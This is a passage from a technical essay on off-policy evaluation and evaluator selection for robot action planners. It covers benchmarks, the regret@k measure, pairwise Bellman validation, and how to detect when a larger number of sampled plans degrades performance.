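That condition is a problem for planners, because a larger N or stronger guidance moves their plans further from the data. The evaluation is therefore probably least reliable for the settings that most need checking. Paine and colleagues' policies also varied a hundredfold in learning rate and sixteenfold in network width, so many were probably easy to tell apart. The difference between N = 4 and N = 8 may be much harder to detect.

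*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes estimating a policy's return accurately from choosing the best policy. An estimator that is 20 points too high for every policy has a large error but still picks the best one. The benchmark therefore also measures rank correlation and *regret@k*, the difference in true return between the best policy overall and the best of the k policies the estimator ranks highest. A low regret@5 helps someone who can try five policies in the environment, but a strictly offline user has to commit to one.

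The benchmark has two parts. In one, the policies were trained on the same data that the evaluator uses, so they tend to choose actions similar to those in the data. In the other, the policies were trained online and may behave quite differently, which makes them harder to evaluate. An aggressive planner could resemble the policies in either part, depending on how far its search takes it from the data.

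### Choosing an evaluator

Off-policy evaluation has settings of its own, which Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call a chicken-and-egg situation. They proposed a selection method without such settings. A simpler idea is to compare evaluators by their squared error on held-out transitions, where the error of a candidate Q_i is

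δ_i = Q_i(s, a) − r − γ Q_i(s′, π(s′))

Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain why this can favour the wrong candidate when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent in state A receives no reward and moves to B or C with equal probability. B gives a reward of 0, C gives a reward of 1, and the episode ends. With γ = 1, the true values of A, B and C are 0.5, 0 and 1. The correct function has a squared error of 0.25 on the first step and 0 on the second. A wrong function with values of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75 has an error of 0.0625 on each step, for a total of 0.125. It has the lower total error because it understates how much the outcome depends on chance.

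Their method, pairwise Bellman validation, avoids squaring the error. For each pair of candidates, it calculates the held-out average of

(Q_i(s, a) − Q_j(s, a)) δ_i

It takes the absolute value and subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the two candidates. Each candidate's score is its worst result against any other candidate, and the candidate with the lowest score is selected. Because δ_i is not squared, random variation averages out. In the example, before the penalty, the correct function scores 0 and the wrong one scores 0.0625 per episode.

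An earlier method from 2025, LSTD-Tournament, multiplies δ_i by Q_j rather than by the difference. Its guarantees can weaken when candidates are nearly alike, which may happen when their settings are similar. The simplest version of van der Laan and colleagues' method was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament on a simulated Hopper robot. On the full version of Fu and colleagues' benchmark, LSTD-Tournament had lower errors, but the differences were small compared with the total error.

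These methods choose among estimates of one policy's value, so a user comparing six values of N would have to repeat the process for each. The guarantees are also relative to the best candidate, which may be poor. And the theory assumes the data cover all the states and actions the policy reaches, which is false if the planner pushes the ball into a wall that no recorded trip touched.

### Warning signs without trial runs

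The winner's apparent advantage over the average candidate grows with N for any critic. Growth faster than m_N is more informative because it can mean that a small group of plans has unusually high scores, though those plans could be excellent rather than infeasible. The size of the growth can also mislead, as MolmoAct2's collapse shows. Between N = 4 and N = 16, the advantage grew by a factor of 1.99 on the Goal suite and 1.58 on LIBERO-10, compared with 1.72 for normally distributed scores. This growth would have raised the most concern about Goal, where the robot still succeeded most often, and less about LIBERO-10, where it succeeded least often.

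Disagreement among critics reveals only the errors they do not share. In the two-critic example, the gap between their scores for the winner averages 1.30, which is the first critic's separate error. The gap does not include the shared error, which is also 1.30. A large gap shows that the predicted return is too high, but not that a smaller N would work better, because independent errors need not make the choice worse. Greater disagreement about the winners than about the other candidates is more worrying, since the planner may then be choosing plans because their scores are uncertain. MolmoAct2's ranking included a penalty for disagreement among ten critics and still collapsed.

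Distance from the data can reveal that a policy has drifted, but Lin and colleagues' test of conservative Q-learning showed that the setting that keeps the policy closest to the data is not always the best. A distance measure can also miss drift that builds up over many decisions. Every action chunk that MolmoAct2 executed was a sample from its own generator, so each might have looked normal when tested at a recorded state. The unfamiliar states appear only after several choices, so finding them requires running the robot or simulating it with a dynamics model.

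*User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* proposes letting the user choose, at run time, the setting that offline data cannot determine. This suits N and guidance strength, which can be changed without retraining. If a few trial runs are possible, they can quickly reveal a severe failure. Without ranking, MolmoAct2 rarely failed on the clean condition, so three failures in a row after switching to N = 4 would have been strong evidence of a problem. Smaller declines take many more episodes to detect. A user would need about 145 episodes at each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between Cube-Double's 77% success at N = 4 and its 62% at N = 32, at the usual 5% significance level.
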